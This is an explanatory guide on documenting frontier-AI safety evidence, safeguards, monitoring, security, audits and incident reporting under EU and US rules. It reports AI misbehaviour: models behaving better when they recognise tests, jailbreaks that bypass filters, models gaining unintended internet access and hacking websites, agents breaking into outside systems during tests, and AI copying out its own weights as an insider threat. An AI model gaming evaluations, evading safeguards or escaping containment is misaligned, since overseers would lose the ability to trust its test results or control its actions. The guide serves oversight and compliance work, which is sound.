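> The evaluator had access to the 2 October version of the model, including the model's chains of thought, for 12 business days. It did not have the training data or our internal test results, and it did not test the final release. It also asked for the version without refusal training, but we declined for security reasons. Its finding that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons therefore applies only to the model with refusals in place.

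The last sentence is the most important because it connects the missing access to a conclusion. The evaluator should write or approve the statement, since the developer may not know which gaps mattered. Under the Code, the evaluator can also send its account of access directly to the AI Office.

### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well or hides an ability because it recognises a test, the results are not a reliable guide to what it will do outside the test, and collecting more transcripts doesn't fix this.

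peralice measured the effect directly in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line moved Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and used a single environment and an unusually blunt hint. Even so, the difference between the two models suggests that a developer can't assume that a new version will react to tests as the last one did.

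Recent system cards report on models' awareness of being tested in increasing detail. Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview has sections on test awareness that the model doesn't put into words, on inhibiting the model's internal representations of test awareness, and on awareness of graders during training. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the rates of test awareness as "significant".

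*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic produced the number in the November card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

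cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism, because the 43% could mean that the audit badly understates misbehaviour or that it is nearly right. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds 20 cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 2%, and awareness influenced the model in 430 transcripts. If all 20 cases were among the other 570, the rate without awareness would be 3.5%. The true rate could be higher still if the model tends to recognise the scenarios that would have tempted it most.

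A developer can better estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested lowered its misbehaviour rate by reporting the rate separately for transcripts with and without signs of awareness. This comparison takes little work, but the two groups may contain different kinds of scenario. It is better to run the same scenarios twice and change only the awareness, either by suppressing the relevant internal representations or by making the test look more realistic. A developer that has made neither comparison should say next to the headline rate that it doesn't know how much awareness lowered that rate.

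## Documenting safeguards, monitoring plans and security

In the ransomware example, the developer could release its model only because filters, account checks and identity checks kept the risk below its limits. That decision depends on those safeguards being switched on, withstanding attack and continuing to work after release. Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's Code therefore requires the Model Report to describe every safety mitigation, explain why it is robust enough and state its limitations. The report must also cover the security mitigations that protect the model from theft or tampering.

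### What to record about a safety mitigation

Safety mitigations include removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and giving vetted users access first. Each one should have its own entry in the file, stating the risk it addresses, how it works, which versions have it, the evidence that it still works under attack, its known limits and its owner. The Code requires most of this content but doesn't prescribe the form.

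The amount of evidence should depend on how heavily the developer relies on a measure. Under the Code, a filter that reduces an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level needs much broader and deeper testing than a backup measure. The developer must consider whether the measure works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed it, and how likely it is to become less effective.

The table fills in an entry for the input and output filter in the ransomware example, with invented details.

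| Field | Full entry | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Cyber offence: criminal groups use the model to write exploits for ransomware attacks. | The same |
| How it works | One classifier scores each request and another scores the answer as the model writes it. Above a score of 0.8, the system stops the answer and logs the event. | The same, without the score |
| Versions | On in the app, the coding tool, the API and the contractors' rating platform. Off for 140 vetted security firms and the internal test version. We checked every route on 1 March. | The same |
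| Evidence under attack | In February, outside teams made 30 attempts to get exploits from the release version, with up to 40 hours for each. Three succeeded (10%, 95% interval 3% to 26%). Annex C has the transcripts. | The figures, without the transcripts |
| Known limits | We tested only in English. The filter stops 1.5% of legitimate security requests (30 of 2,000). Annex C describes the weaknesses that the three successful attempts exposed. | The first two sentences |
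| Owner | Name and deputy. Next review on 1 June, or before any new version. | Job title and review date |

The developer used the 10% success rate as the best estimate in its risk calculation. The top of the interval is close to the 25% used in the cautious version, so a reader can see where that part of the safety margin came from.

A safeguard's limits can include its effects on other safeguards. According to the Code, for example, training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The entry for that training should therefore refer to the monitoring it might weaken.

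The owner should be one person, so that someone notices when the review date passes. That person can work in the product team, but somebody else should judge whether the measure is good enough. The Code encourages this separation at the top of the company. One way for a company to show that it has allocated responsibilities properly includes having an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or products.

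### Anthropic's 2025 report and its successors

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a useful example of how to present evidence about a filter. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the company's name for the stricter protections it applied once it couldn't rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic thought such people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about "universal jailbreaks", techniques that bypass a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

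Anthropic placed filters on requests and answers, and ran slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards. It tested an early version of the filters with a public challenge to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four answered all eight. These four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Their answers usually contained less detail than an unfiltered model would have given.

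Anthropic also explained why these results might not apply to the released model. The filters it deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat. It also published some results that look poor at first, such as its filters blocking only 64.6% of items in one public test of hazardous knowledge. That test leaves out the most dangerous questions, so a good filter shouldn't block everything in it.

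The report also covers repairs to filters. When Anthropic trained a new filter on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the filter took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it could take days. An entry should always give both the attack success rate and the false alarm rate, because a developer can make any filter look strong by having it block more.

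Evidence from attacks goes out of date quickly. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A result such as "50 hours of skilled human work" is now weak evidence of how long an attacker with similar tools would need. The entry should give the date of each test and state whether the attackers used AI.

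Anthropic has described its safeguards in company-wide risk reports since February 2026. The August report revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

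The 2025 report promised regular checks that safeguards worked consistently across "product surfaces". Nobody checked the contractors' platform, perhaps because it isn't a product. Anthropic now says its February 2026 report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". One internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual monitoring could not reveal the problem.

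The "versions" field should list every route to the model, including those for contractors, staff and outside testers, and note which safeguards depend on the same switch. The developer can check each route by sending a harmless request designed to trigger the filter, then confirming that the system blocked and logged it.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent on the platforms. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but has changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low".

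The search is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very few harmful exchanges. A developer should also read a random sample of the unflagged exchanges, although at this scale a sample can't rule out a large number of misses. Even if all 1,000 exchanges in a sample were harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could still be about 0.3%, or 400,000 in 133 million.

### Monitoring after release

Safeguards can weaken after release as attackers learn and users connect the model to new tools. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires a developer to keep gathering information about whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A developer that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

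A monitoring plan should state what the developer watches, by what method, what reading triggers action and who acts. The methods find different problems:

- User reports are cheap and good at revealing false alarms and visible harm, but criminals won't report their own successes.
- Bug bounties find weaknesses before criminals use them, if the price is right. In 2025, Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour if finding one took 50 hours. It planned to watch for black-market sales in case its prices were too low.
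- Privacy-preserving logs let a developer count suspicious patterns across all its traffic without staff reading ordinary conversations. They are useless wherever logging is off.
- Outside researchers find problems that the developer didn't think to look for. The Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing customers' data.

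Only the developer can monitor some things, such as a chain of thought that it hides from users. The plan should assign this monitoring to a named team.

Anthropic's 2025 plan had most of the necessary parts, but no numerical triggers. It listed seven things to monitor and gave the company's Responsible Scaling Officer 30 days to investigate and correct any "meaningful change" that could weaken the case for its safeguards. It did not define a meaningful change, and it called the listed responses "potential courses of action rather than commitments", so an officer could follow the plan and still do very little.

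In the same report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It could have turned this figure into a trigger by promising to add safeguards once such jailbreaks had worked on 18 of the previous 90 days (one day in five). A second limit on consecutive days would also help, because someone who needs weeks of advice could do much more with 18 days in a row than with 18 scattered ones.

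For the ransomware model, a plan without triggers might read: "We continuously monitor for misuse and take appropriate action." The table shows a plan with triggers, using the conditions the developer set when it approved the release.

| What the developer watches | Method | Trigger | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the cyber filter | Bug bounty, public forums, daily automated attacks | An attack works on most test requests | The filter's owner starts a fix within 24 hours. If the attack still works after seven days, the head of safety reopens the release decision. |
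| Groups attempting ransomware | Banned accounts, threat intelligence | Ten in a quarter, or more than 25 in a year | The misuse team investigates at ten. The head of safety reopens the decision above 25. |
| Whether the filter is on | Daily test requests through every route | One request that the system fails to block or log | The engineer on call closes that route within an hour. |
| False alarms | User reports, monthly samples of logs | More than 3% of legitimate security requests | The filter's owner adjusts it, then repeats the attack tests. |
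| The model's hacking ability | Outside researchers, monthly reruns of the simulated networks | Success on 35% of the networks | The head of safety reopens the decision. |

A trigger should give early warning without frequent false alarms. The developer expected 20 groups a year, or five a quarter. If attempts are independent, a trigger set at seven groups would give a false alarm in about one in four quarters, while a trigger set at ten would do so in only about one in 30.

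Low readings from misuse monitoring can also mislead. Anthropic's (2026) threat intelligence report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that was illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. Strong safeguards could explain this, but so could fewer users or misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. The report covers the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from it. A developer can estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses by having a test team misuse the model and counting how often the monitoring catches it.

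Developers also need to review the records they keep. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. A monitoring plan should therefore state what share of the records a person or a model reviews, and how soon.

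A trigger is of little use if the developer can change it as soon as a reading gets close to it. thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, and to demand much stronger reasons for loosening a rule when an event is pending. Both are good defaults for monitoring too. Some triggers will turn out to be badly chosen, so the developer needs a way to change them. It should first take the action the old trigger required, then record the old and new values and who approved the change.

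### The Security Goal

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its filters, account checks or monitoring, so all the safety mitigations depend on security. The Code requires a developer to define a Security Goal specifying which attackers its security must be able to stop.

The security goal must cover at least two kinds of threat. The first is an outside group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The second is insider threats, including accidental leaks. The Code's examples of insiders include disgruntled staff, senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights.

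The developer must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but the developer of a model with obvious military value would struggle to justify leaving them out.

A clear Security Goal also states which attackers it excludes. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Because Anthropic published the change, readers could see which attackers the standard no longer covered. A developer that copied the exclusion into a Security Goal would probably not comply with the Code, which covers senior researchers and infiltrators.

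The Code suggests comparing security measures with outside guidance, such as a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND describes five security levels, based on the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
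| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

The Code's minimum is closest to SL3. A developer that claims to meet a level should list any recommended measures it lacks, because a company with only half of them could still call itself "broadly aligned with SL3".

The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Otherwise, they last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

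### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 of the Code divides security measures into five groups. The right-hand column suggests evidence for the file.

| Group | Main measures | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Strong logins, phishing filters, rules for portable drives, prompt software updates | The share of devices with current updates |
| Protection of stored weights | A register of every copy, encryption, guarded data centres, protected hardware while the model runs | The date someone last checked the register against the actual copies |
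| Access through software | Approved people and programs only, code reviews, limits on how fast data can leave | The number of people with direct access, and the latest six-monthly check |
| Insider threats | Background checks, staff training, sealed environments for models, checks for tampering with training data | The share of staff with access who have passed a check |
| Assurance | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties, intrusion detection, a response team | The findings, and how long each repair took |

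For many of these measures, a number is more convincing than a description. For example, if a model's weights take up one terabyte and a gateway lets out no more than one gigabyte a day, copying the weights through that gateway would take about 1,000 days. The file should also show that the limit works and that no other route bypasses it.

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in the Model Report. It can also introduce measures in stages as its models become more capable. A security entry for an imaginary developer might read:

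> Our Security Goal covers outside groups of ten professionals with a budget of €1 million, and any one employee, including an administrator. It does not cover a state agency that makes stealing this model a top priority. We use every measure in Appendix 4 except protected hardware on 200 older servers. Those servers hold no complete copy of the weights, and two people must approve any access to them. In January, an outside team spent six weeks trying to steal a dummy file the size of the weights. The team reached one internal network but not the file. We closed that route on 9 February.

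The entry records that the attackers partly succeeded and gives the date of the repair, which makes it more convincing than an unexplained statement that the security review found no major problems. The outside team's own report also belongs in the Model Report, on the same terms as external evaluators' reports.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

An attacker gains little from knowing that a developer encrypts its weights or pays for bug reports. Exact settings and unfixed vulnerabilities are much more useful, so they belong in the confidential version.

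| Subject | Safe to publish in most cases | Confidential only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mitigations | Purpose, coverage, attack results, false alarm rate | Classifier scores, successful attack prompts, unrepaired weaknesses |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches, who acts, how quickly, how often it had to act | Detection rules, and any trigger that would tell attackers how much they can do unnoticed |
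| Security | Attackers covered and excluded, groups of measures, the date and overall result of outside reviews | Network plans, locations of the weights, names of people with access, unrepaired weaknesses |

Developers have already published a good deal at this level of detail. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security control that it planned for ASL-3, including requiring several people to approve access to the weights and planting decoys such as fake weights. Knowing that decoys exist may even deter a thief, as long as their locations stay secret. The list described plans and was explicitly non-binding, so it was not evidence that the controls worked.

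Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report gives attack results, bounty prices and repair times. It withholds the details of its threat models and its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms, but it names both subjects. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one item only as "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell what it is about. Anthropic's policy did not require its public risk reports to mark redactions until July.

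Developers can often publish an abstracted version of a sensitive passage instead of removing it. The Next Web reports that Claude, in its review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. For a failed safeguard, such a version could give the type of safeguard, how long it failed, how many people could have exploited the failure and whether the developer has fixed it, without explaining how to reproduce the failure.

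## Proving compliance and recording audit findings

Before releasing the ransomware model, the developer had outside teams attack its filter and planned to send daily test requests to confirm that the filter stayed on. The developer can report both in a sentence, but an auditor or regulator will want to see the transcripts and logs.

To show that it kept a commitment to test its safeguards regularly, a developer needs a record made at the time, with enough detail for a sceptical outsider to discover whether the claim is false. Writing "We test our safeguards regularly" only states what the company believes. If Anthropic had kept a log of filter checks for each route, for example, anyone who compared it with a full list of routes would have seen that the contractors' platform was missing from the log.

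### An evidence table

The simplest way to organise this evidence is a table with one row per commitment. These rows continue the ransomware example, with invented details.

| Commitment | Action | Record | Date | Person responsible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers attack the cyber filter before each release. | Outside teams made 30 attempts on the release version. | The teams' own reports and all 30 transcripts | 26 February | The filter's owner | The teams worked only in English, and nobody tested the identity checks. |
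| The filter runs on every public and contractor route to the model. | A script sends test requests through all four routes every day. | A log of each request and whether the filter blocked it | Daily since 1 March | Head of platform engineering | There is no log for 11 and 12 April. |
| Everyone with access to the weights passes a background check first. | Security staff compared the access list with the completed checks. | Dated copies of both lists: 57 of 60 people had passed. | 15 January | Head of security | Three contractors had access without a check until 16 January. |

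The developer should copy each commitment word for word from its framework, with the version number. This makes vague commitments easy to spot, because nobody can say what record would show that the developer took "appropriate action". If a reviewer finds no gap, the last column should say so and name the reviewer, since an empty cell could also mean that nobody checked.

The developer can't use the missing April log to show that the filter was on, but the gap doesn't mean that it was off. Other records may show whether it was running. If the filter normally blocks about 2,000 requests a day and blocked 1,900 on 11 April, it was almost certainly running for most of that day.

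The background checks are a more serious problem because the developer broke its commitment. Its lawyers may not want that in writing, but if the developer deletes the row and later says it followed its framework, it will be making a statement its own staff know is false.

### What to keep, and for how long

Measure 10.1 of the Code of Practice covers the technical records that the AI Office can ask to inspect. They describe in detail the model's architecture, how the developer has built the model into other systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. The developer must keep the records up to date and retain them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

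| Record | Minimum period | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical records under Measure 10.1 | 10 years | The model's release on the EU market |
| Model Documentation Form, including old versions | 10 years | The model's release on the EU market |
| Data gathered for serious incident reports under the Code | 5 years | The incident or the record, whichever is later |
| Full text of passages redacted under SB 53 | 5 years | Not specified |

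In AGORA's copy, SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted information "for five years" but doesn't specify when that period starts. The safest approach is to count from the last day the redacted document was on the company's website.

Measure 10.1 also requires a developer to keep track of its main processes and decisions, and of its reasons for relying on a particular method. The ten-year minimum applies to the technical records, but the developer should keep its records of decisions for as long. An inspector in 2036 could see from a test result that a model scored 28%, but would need the decision records to learn why the developer thought that was low enough.

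The developer of a model released in March 2027 must be able to produce the records for ten years, until March 2037. By then the testing tools may no longer run and most of the people who used them may have left, so the developer should keep the test code and store logs in plain formats. It can also calculate a cryptographic hash of each important file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and give the hash to an outside party the same day. This makes it much easier to prove later that nobody rewrote the record after something went wrong.

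### How to record an audit finding

An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. A developer with a weak framework could easily pass such an audit, while a safer developer with an ambitious framework could fail.

The outside reports that the Code requires under Measure 7.4 are evaluations of the model and reviews of security. The developer should link each finding to the relevant page of the outside report instead of paraphrasing it. The same form works for findings from an audit, an evaluation or a security review. This one is for an imaginary Illinois audit:

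| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the cyber filter ran on all four routes from 1 March to 31 December 2027. We did not assess how well the filter works. |
| Standard applied | Framework version 3.2, which says "every route, every day". |
| Access given | All test logs, the routing code and interviews with four engineers. The developer refused access to customers' conversations for privacy reasons. |
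| Finding | Logs are missing for 4 of the 90 days we chose at random. |
| Severity | Medium. The developer cannot show that it kept the commitment, but we saw no sign of misuse. |
| Developer's response | Accepted. Two software updates stopped the logging. We now store a second copy elsewhere and send an alert if either copy is missing. |
| Deadline | 31 March 2028. We will check 30 new days before closing the finding. |

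The number of days sampled affects how many missing logs a finding implies for the whole period. Four days with missing logs out of 90 sampled suggest about 14 in the full 306 days, though sampling error makes anything from about 5 to 33 plausible. A developer that promised only to find the four missing logs would not address any missing from days outside the sample.

The auditor and developer should agree on the standard and the severity levels before the audit starts. If the framework says "regularly", for example, they need to settle whether that means daily or quarterly before either side knows which answer would produce a finding. A workable scale is "high" if a failure could have contributed to catastrophic harm, "medium" if the developer broke an important commitment or can't show that it kept one, and "low" if the only problem is untidy records.

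The developer may reject a finding, but both the finding and the developer's objection should stay in the file. If the developer misses the deadline for a finding, the original date should also stay in the file, along with the new date and the name of whoever approved the extension.

### Who counts as independent

It is harder to decide who should do the checking. The Code requires external evaluators to be independent, but a company usually pays its auditor and chooses which documents to hand over.

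The AI Office is trying to make the test of evaluators' independence more exact. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office proposed a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence at a July 2026 workshop attended by experts from 19 organisations. Their feedback was positive overall, but they raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office published its replies in October and said its views may change.

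Scoring evaluators on their independence would help a developer explain its choice, but too strict a threshold could leave very few eligible firms. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked for a developer or hope to test its next model. Requiring the developer to pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and barring it from dismissing an auditor partway through, would remove some of the pressure to please the developer.

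Access and independence can also conflict. An evaluator with the same access as an employee can find problems that an outsider would miss, but depends on the company's goodwill to keep that access. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on such "embedded evaluations" in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report had the opposite problem, since it relied on a document the company had written. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It didn't, but when a company has a veto, readers of a favourable review can't know how many unfavourable ones it has blocked. The audit record should therefore state who could block or edit the report, whether or not they did.

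### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. News reports differ on the date and the recipients.

The AI Office most likely sent its first requests for information on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits the account of Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, who told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), gives 29 August, but the requests had already been in the news for three days by then.

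The Commission sent out two sets of questions, which makes it unclear how many companies received each. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security. The Commission has not published a list of recipients or said how many were asked about safety and security.

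Huxiu's claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the August safety request is doubtful for at least some of them. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the request to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report that the requests went mainly to firms without such informal contact, and notes that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

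The questions about safety covered four subjects:

- how the developer protects its models and their physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access it gives external evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors use of a model after release.

An evidence table and a set of audit findings would cover much of this. The response and deadline fields are meant to address the question about outside recommendations.

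The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says supervision was very cooperative until August and that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, so it can compare a developer's answers with what others tell it.

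The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected anyone in the EU.

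By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for those purposes. Huxiu argues that the duties to document, test and report therefore do not cover unreleased models, since they all depend on the developer placing a model on the market.

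The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. These agents' escape onto the internet doesn't seem to meet that definition, because nobody intended them to escape.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires a company with a systemic-risk model on the market to assess and mitigate risks from that model's development as well as its sale and use. Stanciuc's sources also suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is strong if the escaped model was already on the market, reasonable if the company released it later, and weak if it was never released. The file's record of when each version went on the market could therefore decide the case.

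Developers shouldn't rely on the exemption when deciding what to record. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use, so the developer needs much of the same evidence for California anyway.

### Penalties and false statements

In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than its turnover for the year.

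The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, for refusing access to a model, or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The person who signs an answer should therefore have the evidence for each statement in front of them, and the developer should keep the request, the answer and the sources together.

As well as fining a developer, the Commission can order it to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Cornelißen explains that the Commission and the developer normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding. Each of those commitments needs its own row in the evidence table.

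An implementing regulation has governed these cases since 10 August, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces it. It covers technical access to models, the choice of independent experts, and the developer's right to see the case file and answer preliminary findings. A developer with good records can use that right to correct a factual mistake before the Commission decides on a fine.

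The American penalties are much smaller. California can penalize large developers up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or breaking their own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, as in California, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

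A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with revenue in the tens of billions, so the number of violations matters. A developer that skips a promised weekly check for a year may have committed one violation or 52. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

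The belief must therefore be reasonable as well as honest. Suppose a safety manager sincerely writes that "our filters run on every route to the model", but nobody has checked. A court might find it unreasonable to make such a definite claim without evidence. The defence would be much stronger if the manager had relied on a complete list of routes and a clean log, even if the log later turned out to have a bug.

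These rules also give developers a reason to promise less, because a statement that a company "may consider additional monitoring" is almost impossible to violate, unlike a commitment to a daily check.

### How outside reviewers scored the documents

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI found a lot of such language when they scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

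Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
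| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is more useful to a developer than the ranking. A company with the median score could triple it by copying commitments that its competitors have already made. It could gain most in governance, which requires no new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks they hadn't already listed.

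The absolute scores deserve less weight. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of the same people, and it applies the standards of industries with decades of practice to a very young one. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their criteria measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. The frameworks also date from before SB 53 took effect.

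Other reviewers have given quite different scores. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of far more capable AI. Anthropic came first in both exercises, but 34% sounds like a clear failure and C+ like a modest pass, so the order of the companies is more informative than the marks.

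The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures only what companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover subjects from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New indicators and newly added companies, such as xAI, which scored 14, may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, so it is possible to disclose nearly everything on the list. But the index is a poor measure of safety, because a company can gain points by disclosing a serious weakness.

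Scores based mainly on public documents also miss whatever a developer tells only regulators, such as the contents of a Model Report. More importantly, they can't show whether a company keeps its promises. When Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic's framework first, the company's bioweapon filters had been off on its contractors' platform for about seven months. An auditor who tested every route to the company's models could have found this in an afternoon, but nobody could have learned it from reading the framework.

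## Reporting incidents

Regulators want the worst failures reported within days, whereas an auditor may find a failure months after it happened. The developer first has to decide whether an event must be reported, and the same event can be reportable in the EU but not in California or New York.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's Code of Practice also sets reporting deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

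The legal basis for that addition is uncertain. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Code gives priority to the Act's own definitions, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the four harms. A signatory would find this harder to argue, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting that kind of breach.

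California's term, "critical safety incident", is narrower. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
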